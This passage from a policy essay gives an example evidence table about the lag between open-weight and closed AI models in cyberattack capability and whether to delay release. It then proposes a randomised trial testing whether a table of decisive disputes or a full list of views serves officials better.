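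| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Dispute | How many months do open-weight models trail closed ones in their ability to carry out cyberattacks? |
| Options affected | Allow publication at once, or delay publication of the open-weight models with the strongest cyber abilities |
| Estimates | About four months on short tasks; almost seven in simulated attacks on networks; six to ten for models released between January and September 2025 |
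| Why they differ | The tests measure different skills, and the gap may have changed over time. Two closed models made large jumps in April 2026, and open models may or may not follow quickly. |
| If the gap is six months or more | Defenders can fix most flaws before open-weight models can exploit them, so a delay postpones the benefits of the model and adds little protection. |
| If the gap is shorter | A delay that makes up the difference gives defenders the rest of the time they need. |
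| Main assumption | Defenders need six months. If they need a year, a delay adds protection under every estimate above. |
| Left to governments | How much benefit to give up for fewer attacks, and whether to count attacks in other countries |
| Evidence that would help | How long it takes for fixes to reach most users, and a new measurement of the gap after each major closed release |
| Dissent | One author thinks that a delay would achieve nothing because foreign developers would publish comparable models anyway. |

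A minister who thinks open models are too valuable to delay and one who wants to ban them could both accept every line of this entry. Its weakest part is the six-month figure, because the choice depends on it as much as on the gap, and readers can see that it is an assumption. The entry would be little use to a country with no power over any open-weight developer. That country's version might compare paying for better defences now with waiting.

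All this would add work for people who are already busy. Bommasani advises against asking the *International AI Safety Report* to build consensus as well as summarise evidence, because the summary alone takes more than a hundred people many months. A table for one subject would be a sensible start. The UN panel could also use the thematic briefs it may publish between annual reports. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that these briefs receive less scientific scrutiny, so they would suit a new set of options better than a new claim about the evidence.

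### A trial of the two formats

Governments could test fairly cheaply which format serves them better. Researchers would randomly assign officials to one of two versions of the same evidence, one that opens with a table of decisive disputes and one that lists every view by subject. Officials would have 30 minutes to read their version and choose among three policies. If 50% of officials chose well with one version and 65% with the other, the researchers would need about 170 officials per version to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

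They would also need to define a good choice without assuming that one policy is right. They could ask each official which expert views seem most plausible and how much various losses matter, then check whether the official's choice follows from those answers. A disguised historical case, such as an outbreak of animal disease, would also let them compare the choices with what happened.

Officials would then face an unexpected second decision whose options weren't in the front table. If officials who had read the table did worse on it than those who had read the full list, the worry about future choices would be justified, and the table would need more sets of options or clearer links to the annex. The researchers could also ask officials which study they would pay for, whether they would postpone the decision, and whether they remembered the minority view.

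Asking readers "Which policy does this report recommend?" would directly test the objection that the format prescribes a policy. The report recommends none, so if many readers of the table named one, the format would be prescribing in practice, however carefully the writers had worded it. The researchers should also vary how the table presents uncertainty, because officials might favour whichever policy has a single number beside it. According to *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, people tend to prefer a 30% chance of a gain to a chance of between 20% and 40%, although they also want scientists to be open about uncertainty.
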